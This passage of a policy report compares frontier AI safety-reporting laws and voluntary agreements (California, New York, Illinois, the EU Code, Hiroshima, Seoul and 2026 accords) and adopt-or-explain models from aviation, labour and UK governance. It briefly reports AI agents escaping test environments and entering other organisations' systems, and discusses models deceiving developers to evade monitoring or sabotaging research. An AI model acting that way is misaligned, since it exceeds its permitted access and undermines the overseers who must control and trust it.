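In the last round of amendments to SB 53, legislators responded to objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and making reports on internal use confidential, according to the Assembly committee. New York's law had a similar history. The initial bill included a duty to use third-party evaluators, which met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the law in December 2025, and the legislature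 then repealed the whole text and replaced it with one that largely follows California's.

Illinois has brought back the audit requirement. It was the third state to pass such a law and went significantly further than the other two, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. However, the audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

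New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, so officials have no safety grounds for refusing it, although the requirement resembles a licence. New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services, had opened registration by mid-November 2026, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

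| | EU (Code signatories) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Training compute | At least 10²⁵ operations, or designation | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
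| Recipient of confidential reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incidents also to the Attorney General |
| Safety framework | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
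| Summary of internal-use risks | No separate report | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

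The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement, or $365,000 a year, according to the bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered. If a developer's decision depends on the chance of detection and its loss if caught, as in the earlier example, the state laws have to rely mainly on the reactions of customers, investors and other outsiders.

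The penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report serious incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to report one. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue over a violation, because both laws rule out private lawsuits.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), consider them consistent enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers will run the same models in all three states and across the country. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine have the better case on the content of frameworks, because a developer could use one document in all three states. But the developer will have to follow the strictest rule on incidents and audits, which is now usually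 Illinois's.

### Which incidents count

The state laws set short deadlines but define incidents narrowly. A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only other reportable event does not require anyone to be hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

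If thieves copy the weights of a leading model and nobody is injured, the EU Code gives the developer five days to report the theft. The state laws require a report only if someone is later hurt, by which time the thieves may have passed the weights on. According to the Assembly committee, the last amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of incident to those that cause harm. Most near misses therefore fall outside the law, although they are often the best warning of a weak safeguard. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

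California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, starting when the developer discovers it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the report by prolonging its own investigation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

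A report written after only three days will often be wrong about the cause. Developers may file an amended report later, but unlike signatories of the EU Code, they do not have to. Lawmakers who want both speed and understanding could ask for a brief notice within 72 hours, followed by updates and a final report on the European schedule.

### China's filing system

China's reporting requirements depend on a service's potential effect on public opinion rather than the size of its model. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms require the company to file within ten working days of starting the service and to include details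 such as its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of the algorithm.

The Measures therefore cover a very different set of companies. A small company with a popular chatbot may have to file, while a far more capable model that the public cannot use falls outside the Measures. If an international regime took its coverage from existing national laws, American and Chinese developers would report on different things, and their reports would be hard to compare.

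### Compute, revenue, model or company

Training compute is the usual threshold because developers can estimate it in advance and it does not depend on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the state's expert working group on frontier AI, suggests that compute may be the most attractive option for policymakers. According to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive, the report cautions against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as the number of employees, because they may miss important companies.

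A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross it, including some with models no longer near the frontier. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve that amount every year. After one year, such a model needs only 8 × 10²⁵ operations and is no longer covered by the American laws. After four years, it needs 10²⁵ and will soon fall outside the European law too. The real rate may be faster or slower, but lowering the threshold would only delay the problem. The California Legislature recognised this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require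 more legislation.

The state laws may also leave some modified models unreported. They count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, as well as for the original training run, towards a model's total. But New York and California define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a company that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards using little compute is not a frontier developer, because someone else did most of the training. The original developer has to report on the version it released, but perhaps nobody has to report on the modified version, even though it is more dangerous.

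The argument for a revenue threshold is that writing and updating a framework costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. This concern is reasonable for most kinds of regulation but weaker at the frontier, because a company that can pay for more than 10²⁶ operations of training can probably afford a few people to write reports. Revenue is also a poor measure of capability. A developer with billions of dollars from investors may train a leading model before it has much to sell, and would then owe only the basic facts about each release. The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales are growing quickly can spend its busiest year under the lighter rules. They also count affiliates' revenue, which stops a big company from avoiding the stricter rules by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with little income.

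Lawmakers also have to decide whether a reporting duty applies to each model or to the company as a whole. European duties apply mainly to individual models, which suits test results because models differ in their abilities. But new versions appear so often that developers and regulators will disagree about which changes are substantial enough to need a new report. Security, staffing and the authority to stop a release are company-wide matters, so there is no need to describe them again for every model. The state laws sensibly require one framework per company and a separate transparency report for each release.

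Letting officials adjust the threshold would help keep it up to date, but governments have been reluctant to give them that power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change the definition of the developers it covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can recommend changes each year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

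The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate smaller models is the best existing design for an international regime. The threshold would cover most of the relevant developers without dispute, and designation would cover capable models trained with less compute. Designation requires an authority that can test models and defend its decisions in court. Many countries lack one and would need to rely on the findings of those that have one. Countries would also have to agree on the compute threshold. At present, a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train has safety duties in the EU but none under the three state laws.

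### Models used only inside the company

Most reporting duties begin when a developer offers a model to customers. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The American laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger a transparency report. Yet a developer may use an internal model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and the internal model could steal data, sabotage research or escape control.

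California was the first of the three states to address the internal use of frontier models. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must approve it. All three states also require the developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally. None of the laws defines how much use is extensive.

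The duty is weaker than it looks, because a developer must summarise only "any" assessment it has made, and one that has made none has nothing to send. The framework partly closes this gap, since a large developer must describe how it assesses internal risks and then do what it has described. But a developer could comply by promising and carrying out one assessment a year, then sending officials nothing new for the other three quarters, even if it trained and started using a much stronger model in that time.

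An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these risk assessments public. In all three states, the summaries are now exempt from public records laws. Companies have a fair argument for secrecy, because a summary might reveal to competitors that a new model exists and roughly what it can do. But customers, insurers and investors cannot react to summaries they never see, so only a few state officials can put pressure on a developer's internal practices.

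Reporting tied to specific events would work better than reporting on a fixed schedule. A developer could report before it first gives a model access to its code and computing systems, again when the model takes over a substantial part of its research, and whenever tests show a large jump in a dangerous ability. The quarterly summary could then cover anything those reports missed. Someone would have to define each event, but officials would get the information while they could still use it.

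### Laws that may come next

California is planning to go beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a state agency advised by outside experts (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors and would require more openness about automated AI research. Newsom had earlier signed two bills that could supply the independent testers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

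California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both AB 1 and SB 27, writes that AB 1 would build on SB 53 and that SB 27 would let the government limit how much computing power companies use for AI research and how quickly capabilities advance. Under SB 27, California would regulate AI development directly, and reports would become a way to check whether companies obey the limits.

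Congress could undo much of this. No federal law requires frontier developers to report on safety. The Trump administration opposes state laws it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court. A June 2026 order set up a way for developers to give the federal government early access to their models, but participation is voluntary, according to CSIS. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state and local laws specifically on model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

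Each of the three state laws allows officials to designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer that follows those rules then satisfies the state's. Illinois will accept federal rules only if they also require independent audits. None of these provisions mentions foreign law, but a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed letting developers meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules.

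## International reporting on AI so far

Frontier AI developers report on safety only if they choose to, except where national law requires it. Several international agreements encourage them to report. One of these, the Hiroshima reporting framework, has existed long enough to show who reports and what they write.

### How the Hiroshima framework works

The Hiroshima code of conduct had no system for showing whether anyone followed it when the G7 governments agreed it in 2023. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor the code's voluntary use. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20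 organisations from ten countries tested the draft between July and September 2024. They ranged from developers of advanced AI to firms that sell compliance and auditing services. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025.

Any organisation that develops, deploys or provides advanced AI can take part. Participants answer online questions based on the code's eleven actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists the seven areas covered: identifying risks; managing them and securing information; transparency; governance and incidents; labelling AI-generated content; safety research; and using AI for the public good. A severe accident at a frontier developer would mainly concern the first four. Under the seventh, companies can describe beneficial work, such as AI tools for diagnosing tuberculosis.

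The OECD publishes the reports on its website and encourages organisations to update them every year, but nobody checks the answers. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing an organisation as a participant does not endorse or certify it. The framework has no penalty for organisations that stop reporting or exaggerate.

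In a Hiroshima report, an organisation describes what it does about information security, for example. Unlike in a conformity report, it does not have to say whether it meets a particular requirement.

### Who reported, and what they wrote

Nineteen organisations had submitted reports by April 2025. The OECD lists participants from Japan, the United States, Germany, Canada, Korea, Romania and Israel. It lists none from China or from five countries that had organisations in the pilot, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The first round eventually produced 25 reports. The OECD's analysis of that round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations.

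Participants included the leading American companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Salesforce and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu (OECD, 2025). Others were advisory firms and research or educational institutions, whose practices reveal little about the dangers of frontier models.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes large differences between organisations' practices. The bigger technology companies tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while smaller organisations concentrated on their own sectors. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers usually published model cards, but those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders cannot see. Only a few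 large companies were testing watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content.

Several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This fits the idea that a company's own managers are one of the audiences for its reports. But the evidence is weak because it comes from volunteers describing their own experience, and better communication does not necessarily make models safer.

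Some participants said they took part to show support for international norms, others to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. The OECD sees the exercise as a sign of a cultural shift in which transparency is becoming the norm. Twenty self-selected reports cannot establish that, because they do not cover the organisations that stayed away and there was no earlier round to compare them with.

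The OECD also acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. One reason is that its definition of advanced AI included both frontier developers and small teams building regional language models. The participants asked for structured answers, a shared glossary and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. But they strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, which they thought would penalise honesty and discourage participation.

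### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, with separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy other people's systems. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and lets organisations refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them again.

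Separate questions for model developers should make their reports easier to compare, but the main aim of the revision was to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized businesses. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also includes a preparatory school, the Paris public transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and all the leading Chinese developers are missing from it. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round and may report again without a pledge, so they have not necessarily left. Still, an increase in the total number of pledges would not necessarily mean that more frontier developers were taking part.

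Organisations had until 1 September 2026 to submit reports for the OECD's next analysis. It is not clear whether the OECD has completed that analysis. The 2025 analysis covers only the first version, so it cannot show whether the new questions have made the reports more comparable.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 focus much more directly on severe risks. The companies that signed them in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies have no common form to fill in, and no organisation collects the frameworks or judges whether they are adequate.

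Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Some, such as Nvidia, joined the commitments after the summit, so the figure does not mean that 12 of the 16 original signatories kept their promise. Still, it is a fairly good result for a voluntary promise, probably because there was a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. Checking whether a company keeps the promises in its framework is much harder.

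Later frameworks are weaker evidence of what companies will do voluntarily, because California law and the EU Code of Practice also call for them. A company that updates its framework now may be keeping its Seoul promise or obeying the law.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Governments returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Between September and November they issued two international declarations and one proposal, and the White House reached an agreement with American companies, but none of the four created a legal duty.

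The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* came first, on 21 September. Leaders and ministers from 20 states endorsed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The published list of endorsers does not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France or Japan, although the call remained open to other leaders (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

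The call's endorsers asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with independent evaluation and "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The call cannot make this testing mandatory, because its endorsers did not commit to passing any law, and a company can later drop a test it requires of its own staff. The endorsers asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, but did not say which standards or which incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international institution.

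In the same month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The agreement matters because neither country had endorsed the call. But a few days later, President Donald Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate with China while the United States was ahead.

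Trump said this on 29 September, the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

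The accord's four layers therefore create a good deal of reporting, but it all ends at the company's own board, and none of them requires a report to the government or the public. The accord also does not name a standard for the auditor to use, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

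On 3 December, the companies and a White House task force added deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The public will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but may never learn what the auditors find.

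Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents at a virtual meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures across borders, including near misses. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants would first agree on categories of incident and what details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. After a trial, they would decide whether a larger system was workable.

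Most information about frontier safety comes from the developers, who may not know how their models fail in a hospital or a bank. Wong's proposal would collect reports from the people who do, including reports of events too minor for existing laws to cover. It would also help outsiders notice when a developer's reports leave something out. The proposal has no signatories yet. Finland and Norway announced further talks among experts, but they didn't give a timetable or say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

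The Paris Declaration of 9 November covers reports and standards in the most detail. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test methods and results. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

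A standardised format would address the main weakness of the Hiroshima reports if the signatories agreed on one. The declaration, published in full by Government.nl, does not set a date for the format or say who will design it. It also doesn't say who decides which findings are sensitive, so a company could withhold the most worrying ones. The commitment on standards depends on national authorities, so a company in a country that has recognised no standard would have none to follow. The signatories made general commitments to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but they set no deadline for reports and named no body to receive them.

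The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine states and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada's government listed the same signatories and said that others could still sign, according to *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the US government, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

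### Who reports when nobody has to

Different companies accepted different promises in 2026:

| Company | Pledged a Hiroshima report (version 2.0) | Signed the White House accord | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
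| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

OpenAI is the only company that accepted all three. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted only the White House accord, which requires no disclosure to outsiders. This is consistent with companies avoiding disclosures that could hurt them. But an American company would find it hard to refuse a personal request from the president, so politics may explain their choice better than secrecy does. For the same reason, the absence of Chinese and European companies from the accord means little.

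Opponents of a mandate can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported in the first Hiroshima round, when no law required it. Companies have also disclosed safety failures voluntarily. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. California said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold, so the public learned of an incident that mandatory reporting would not have revealed. However, a company can hide a failure that stays internal much more easily than an equally dangerous breach of someone else's system, which the victim may notice.

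Voluntary reporting has been less successful with companies that prefer not to report. The G7's invitation had not persuaded Meta or xAI to pledge a Hiroshima report by 2026. They would have had a strong reason to pledge one if customers treated a missing report as a bad sign, but customers may not know that the reports exist, or may find what they need in model cards and safety frameworks. A legal duty would matter most for these companies and for the Chinese developers, which G7 governments could reach only through access to G7 markets.

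A mandate would also ease the conflict between getting companies to participate and comparing them. The argument that disclosure spreads standards depends on outsiders seeing which developers do better or worse, which is close to the ranking that the Hiroshima participants rejected. Their objection makes sense in a voluntary system, because a company that admits a weakness may look worse than a competitor that never submitted a report. If the law required every frontier developer to report, the competitor could not avoid comparison by staying away. It could still give vague or flattering answers, so honest companies would remain at a disadvantage unless someone checked the reports.

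Making reports mandatory would not be enough to make them comparable. California, for example, requires frameworks from developers but lets each developer decide what its framework contains. The Hiroshima questionnaire asks all respondents about the same subjects, but answering it is voluntary. A mandatory version would still need precise questions about specific measures, and the G7 would have to take those from a more detailed text than its own code of conduct.

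## Duties to adopt a standard or explain the departure

An adopt-or-explain rule names a standard made up of numbered measures and requires a company to follow each measure or to state and justify its departure. A general description, like those in the Hiroshima reports, would not be enough. Suppose measure 12 requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. A developer would have to say whether it does this and, if not, why not. A binding standard would go further and make it illegal to copy the weights without both approvals.

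With open-ended disclosure, a safety measure can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. A busy team skips a test, its report describes the tests it ran, and readers do not know one is missing. If the report has a line for the skipped test, someone has to notice the gap, find a reason for it and get a senior manager to sign. Leaving the line blank breaks the rule, so the authority does not have to prove that skipping the test was dangerous.

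Having to justify a departure can lead companies to adopt measures that take little work, even if nobody reads the reports. If a measure takes two days of staff time and justifying its absence takes three, the company saves a day by adopting it. For a measure that delays a release by months, three days of paperwork hardly matter, and the decision depends on how outsiders react. The explanations also show which measures a company objects to. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice doesn't show this, because Meta may object to only some of the measures.

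### Aviation standards

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), places this kind of duty on states. Under Article 38, a state that finds it "impracticable to comply in all respects" with an ICAO standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, can depart from the standard without ICAO's permission but must give ICAO "immediate notification" of the difference.

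Article 38 does not require a reason, but ICAO's form has a space for one. According to ICAO's *Note on the Notification of Differences and Form of Notification*, the state gives the number of the paragraph it departs from, describes the difference and its effect, and adds its reasons and any date by which it plans to comply. It also chooses one of three categories: A for national rules more exacting than the standard, B for rules that reach the same objective by other means, and C for rules that are less protective or missing. Pasting in extracts from national regulations is not enough.

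States have to declare any differences from a new International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard before it applies. For example, ICAO adopted an amendment on aerodromes on 7 March 2022, gave states until 3 October to notify differences, and applied the amendment from 3 November (ICAO, 2025). The procedure also lets a bloc with its own rules stay in the system. EU countries implement ICAO's carbon-offsetting standard through EU law, and the European Commission (2025) made a proposal on notifying differences from that standard.

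Compliance with Article 38 has often been poor. In 2013, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* called it "far from satisfactory". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* found that over 60% of the states audited from 2022 to 2024 had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences, a slight improvement on the previous three years. By 2024, 188 states, nearly all of ICAO's members, had filed differences electronically, so many states evidently file something without having a reliable way to find all their differences. 80% of states still have trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the official handbooks that pilots and airlines use.

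In 2013, ICAO blamed states' failure to report departures from its standards on missing procedures, untrained staff and frequent amendments. States also found some standards hard to interpret, especially the growing number that set an objective and leave the method open. AI safety standards will probably also need frequent revision and be hard to interpret. There are good reasons to let developers choose the test, but a developer that is unsure what a measure requires cannot easily say whether it departs from it.

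ICAO was also slow to publish. Some of its printed lists of differences came out an average of 22 months after the amendment took effect, and ICAO suspected that such delays discouraged states from reporting. A conformity report on an AI model would be nearly worthless after 22 months, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

The main purpose of Article 38 is to warn pilots and airlines about unfamiliar rules. ICAO has argued that making the differences more visible would also encourage states to comply, but the improvement in notification does not show that they did, because a state can list its departures more fully without ending any of them.

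### Labour conventions that a state has not ratified

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, requires reports even from states that have rejected a standard. Its conventions bind only the states that ratify them. But under Article 19 of the ILO Constitution, every member must put a new convention before its legislature or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances. If that authority does not consent, the government's only remaining duty is to report on its law and practice when the ILO asks. The report must state "the difficulties which prevent or delay the ratification".

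The ILO's Governing Body chooses the subject each year. A committee of experts turns the reports into a General Survey, which delegates discuss at the annual conference. Employers' organisations and trade unions can send their own observations, so the committee does not have to rely on governments' reports alone. The ILO uses the results to decide which standards to revise and where governments need help.

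For the survey published in 2024, about two-thirds of the ILO's 187 members (124 governments) reported. Sixteen countries had sent none of these reports in five years, according to ITCILO's *Employment and Decent Work for Peace and Resilience* (2024), an information note from the ILO's training centre. In *General Survey on Employment and Decent Work for Peace and Resilience*, Markov and Paris (2026) count 128 reports for the 2026 survey, slightly more than in 2024, compared with 114 for a similar survey in 2019. They list obstacles such as informal work and a lack of labour inspectors and money. Such information helps an international body distinguish governments that cannot follow a standard from those that do not want to.

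An AI agreement with a similar clause could require the United States and China to explain why they do not make their developers follow a standard, without requiring them to accept it. Both would first have to join the agreement, as ILO members did by accepting its constitution. The ILO's deadline for putting a convention before the legislature is also worth copying, because it stops governments from ignoring a new standard. The equivalent for companies would be requiring the board to vote on each new version of the standard within a few months.

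### The UK corporate governance code

The UK has applied a "comply or explain" rule to listed companies for more than thirty years. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, publishes a code on how boards should work. The code has broad Principles and more specific Provisions, for example that the chair should be independent when appointed and should serve no more than nine years. The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) requires companies to apply the Principles and "comply with, or explain against the Provisions". Companies may therefore depart from a Provision, but Flockhart, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the UK Listing Rules oblige them to disclose any non-compliance and give reasons.

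An AI standard could have the same two levels. For instance, a developer would have to test for severe risks before release, but could depart from a provision on how many days outside evaluators get with the model if it explained why.

UK companies report far fewer departures than they did a few years ago. In samples of 100 companies, the number disclosing at least one fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). The sample changes every year, but the drop between 2023 and 2024 is too large to be chance. Companies used to give many explanations for departing from the provision that executives' pension contributions should match those of the workforce, but they gave only three in 2025. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton found a somewhat higher rate of departures, with 31% of companies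 not complying in full, down from 35% in 2024.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several companies that reported full compliance but had clearly departed from at least one provision. It does not give the share of companies that did this, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in reported departures is due to better practice.

The explanations vary in quality. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported that the FRC's 2023 review found unexplained departures and stock phrases that would not convince a reader. One company, whose chair was not independent when appointed, wrote only that its directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The FRC wants companies to describe their circumstances, give a convincing reason for the alternative, consider its risks, and say whether and when they will comply, all in plain language.

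The FRC also thinks that investors are too hostile to departures. In guidance for investors and their advisers, the FRC (2026) insists that a well-reasoned departure is not a failure of governance. It believes that suspicion leads companies to declare full compliance even when another approach would serve their shareholders better. That suspicion helps a rule spread a standard, because the reaction of outsiders discourages companies from departing. But it also gives companies a reason to adopt measures that do not suit them, or to falsely claim compliance.

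The earlier example shows how this happens. The developer pays 40 to adopt a standard, and loses 200 if outsiders know it has not. Suppose one departure in four is justified, and would bring no loss if outsiders could recognise it. If they cannot tell which departures are justified, they will treat all of them alike, and each will lose the developer 150, the average of the four. A developer with a safer method of its own then does better to spend 40 on a measure it does not need. Good explanations would protect this developer only if readers could distinguish them from bad ones.

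A recent change to the code suggests that few companies act before they have to. Provision 29 calls for companies to declare how well their internal controls work. The FRC delayed it until financial years starting in 2026 to give companies time to prepare, according to the law firm White & Case (2024). More than half the companies in the FRC's 2025 sample mentioned the provision, but Grant Thornton found that only 1% of firms made the detailed disclosures early.

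### The same rule in AI law

The EU's AI Act has a strict version of the rule. Article 53(4) covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) covers those that pose a systemic risk. Under both, a developer that does not follow an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The developer may depart from the code, but it must show that its own measures fulfil its duties under the Act. By contrast, a UK company that finds an outside review of its board too expensive can say so and leave shareholders to judge. A frontier developer that skipped a safety evaluation for the same reason would break the law even if it explained its decision to the Commission.

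The Act does not require an item-by-item report. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, mention a comparison with the Code of Practice only as one example of how a developer might show that it complies. If the Commission required that comparison and published a summary, outsiders could see where developers such as Meta depart from the Code.

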